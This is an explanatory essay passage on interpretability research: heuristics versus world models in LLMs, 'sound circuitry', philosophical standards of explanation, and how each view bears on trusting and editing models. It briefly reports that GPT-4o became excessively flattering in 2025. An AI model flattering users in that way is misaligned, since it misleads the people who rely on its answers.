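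In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) thinks that if the 2024 report about OthelloGPT's rules is right, they are more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery. Epicycles are circles added to circles, which Ptolemy used to track the planets. OthelloGPT's rules give mostly correct predictions, but they are hard to use for other questions and could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. Mitchell expects bags of heuristics to fail in sufficiently new situations. People probably use heuristics too, but she suspects that limited memory and energy force us to form more abstract models, and that AI systems might need similar constraints.

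Her point about adaptation is testable, and the evidence is mixed. Networks trained on pairs of Othello variants use the same internal representation of the board for both games, which is more abstraction than the comparison with epicycles suggests. But there is much less evidence about how the networks work out who owns each square than about how they represent the board, and nobody seems to have tested the larger board.

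Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, develop the mixed position furthest. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's panel represents a layer. It reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which represents the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. No one is in charge, but the jury has to give a single verdict on the last day.

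They distinguish two ways a model can depend on many parts. Sometimes several parts have to combine because none is sufficient alone, as when Haiku needs both "near 92" and "ends in 5" to reach 95. It is therefore risky to dismiss a shortcut just because it can't produce the answer by itself. In other cases several parts are each sufficient, so removing one changes nothing, and it is risky to treat one circuit as the only one.

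### When a shortcut is part of a sound method

A crude rule inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks a proper method, because other parts of the network may correct for the rule. People often infer otherwise, a mistake Queloz and Beckmann call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The inference is reasonable for pupils, since a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" probably doesn't understand the problem.

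For Haiku's sum, we can calculate when the two crude rules, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size, give an exact answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate of the size has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum of 95, but only about 0.6% for a sum near 900. The same two rules can therefore be reliable for small sums and unreliable for larger ones, depending on how precise the estimate is.

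Nikankin and colleagues didn't commit this fallacy, because they didn't stop at finding one rule and argued that the whole combination of rules explains the answers. But the phrase "bag of heuristics" can lead readers to commit it, because it describes the parts and leaves out how well the combination works.

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry". They use the term for components whose states correspond to the things that matter in the task, and which use that correspondence to get answers right across a stated range of cases. The model must have this circuitry, the input must activate it correctly, and it must control the output. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the circuitry is missing, inactive, wrongly activated or overridden by other components, and the answer alone would not show which.

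They describe research in which these failures came apart:

- Language models contain a circuit that judges whether an argument is logically valid. They are still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content interfere.
- Rai and colleagues found that models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.
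- Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in a paper not yet published, recovered an accurate map from the activations of the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes. On detours and unusually long trips, the network represents its own position too weakly, and noise can then lead it to an illegal turn.

The last result seems to contradict Vafa and colleagues, who reconstructed a map with impossible streets. The two findings are compatible if the network stores a good map but does not always identify its position on it. Vafa and colleagues' result still stands as a measurement of the network's behavior. Under the new diagnosis, though, the likely remedy is to make the network identify its position more reliably rather than to teach it the map. This diagnosis comes from two of the philosophers whose theory it supports, so an independent check would be useful.

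The requirement that sound circuitry be present is the easiest one to mistakenly think a model meets. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that one indicator is whether the structure of the task can be decoded from the model's activations. But Darade and Thorat could decode it even from untrained networks, so a successful probe is poor evidence of sound circuitry. The requirement of control is much more demanding, and experiments that change activations are the only good way to test it.

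Queloz and Beckmann also overstate their best example when they describe Llama's 28 addition neurons as a truly general and reliable algorithm. The evidence covers only sums of numbers up to 100, in a model whose other MLP layers were intact. Llama's mistakes on questions about months support a more modest version of the mixed position. In most of them the model had computed the right sum, so a fairly reliable adding step was feeding an unreliable conversion step.

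"Some of each" can fit any result, just as an unlimited bag of heuristics can. The mixed position is testable only if its holders say in advance which mechanism will control the answer on which inputs. In a 2025 talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas describes some questions about world models as terminological but the most important ones as empirical, and the same seems true here.

### Three standards from philosophy

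Philosophers of science have proposed standards for explanations that give different verdicts on addition and on facts.

Carl Craver, who studies explanation in neuroscience, holds that explaining something means showing how organised parts produce it. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and producing the behaviour changes the part. An account that covers a gap with a word such as "processes" or "encodes" is only a sketch. Philip Kitcher holds instead that explanations unify facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of reasoning.

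The vision researcher David Marr proposed three levels of description and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level describes what the machine does, which is add prices. The middle level describes how it represents numbers as digits and adds them from the right with carries. The bottom level describes the wheels or transistors that do the adding.

| Standard | Addition in Llama | Recall of facts |
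|---|---|---|
| Craver's parts and organisation | Partly met: researchers can name and test many parts, but how the last layers turn circles into an answer remains a sketch | Met for the last step. The earlier lookup has a location but hardly any described parts |
| Kitcher's unification | Met fairly well by six periods that also serve months, weekdays and hours, but not by the range rules | Met by the pattern of adding partial answers, but not by the stored facts |
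| Marr's three levels | The top level is clear apart from errors, and the middle level is partly known | The top and middle levels are known in outline, and the bottom level may have no summary |

Craver's standard favours the first reading because it doesn't require brevity. A complete list of how every neuron responds to each of 1,500 athletes, together with how the responses add up, would explain the lookup by his standard even if no one could read it. The Google DeepMind team did not produce such a list. It identified the role of one neuron but could not identify the roles of most of the others.

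Kitcher's standard favours the second reading wherever the facts are arbitrary. The stored table cannot unify anything, because no pattern links its entries. We can still give a unified explanation of why the model has the table. The training text pairs each name with its facts, and training adjusts the weights until the model predicts them. This explanation covers every stored fact, but it doesn't describe the inside of the network.

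In terms of Marr's levels, the first two readings can both be right about recall. A researcher can have a short, well-tested account of the middle level, in which several components add partial answers, while the table at the bottom level remains unreadable. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, also uses Marr to argue that calling a language model a pattern matcher describes the training pressure on it but leaves out the algorithmic level of the resulting system.

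The levels don't resolve the disagreement about addition, because rules and circles both describe the middle level. By Kitcher's standard, the circles better explain the part of the computation they cover, since one formula replaces many labels. Neither description is better by Craver's standard until an experiment distinguishes them. Choosing a standard therefore can't replace a comparison of the two on the same neurons, which is still missing.

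### Trusting, predicting and editing

The three readings lead to different advice for someone who has to rely on a model or change it.

| Reading | To trust an answer | To predict a new case | To change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules explain the model | Check that enough relevant rules support the answer | Work out the answer the rules favour | Strengthen or remove particular rules |
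| The rules are only a catalogue | Test the model on many similar cases | Run the model | Retrain it or steer broad patterns of activity |
| Reliable and unreliable parts coexist | Check that a reliable part controls the answer | Work out which part will control it | Give the reliable part more control |

The second row best describes current practice on trust. Potts, who defends interpretability, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects the tests to break down eventually. His example is GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits. He acknowledges that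 he doesn't yet have a success story for interpretability in safety.

But finding a heuristic can reveal failures that testing misses. Queloz and Beckmann describe a GPT-2 model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model classified reviews reliably, but its attention heads used the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Replacing one name with another often reversed the classification. Test reviews with the same pattern of names would never have shown this failure, and a researcher who knew the heuristic could have predicted it.

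Examining a model's internals can also raise confidence in its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. They found that its suggestion to ask about vision passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested a symptom of gallbladder disease, the rival diagnosis. A doctor could reasonably trust this answer more than one that followed directly from the words in the prompt, but the experiment covers a single case, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it justifies only local trust.

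Redundancy causes the most trouble when researchers edit a model. Removing every neuron with a given label left Llama able to solve about two thirds of the sums that the label covers, so deleting one rule is not a reliable way to delete an ability. Facts are also hard to edit. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the network, even when they have strong evidence that the concept is stored in another. Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes to most facts, so an edit that blocks one route may leave another open.

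Adding control over when a model uses its abilities may be easier than removing an ability. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Venhoff and colleagues on the steps a reasoning model takes in its written working, such as planning, checking and going back. The base model, which lacks the extra reasoning training, already had the same activation patterns. Using a simple classifier to choose the next step and steer the base model towards it closed most of the gap between the two models. If this holds more widely, developers could improve some abilities by changing when a model uses the mechanisms it already has, though this would not help with facts the model never stored.
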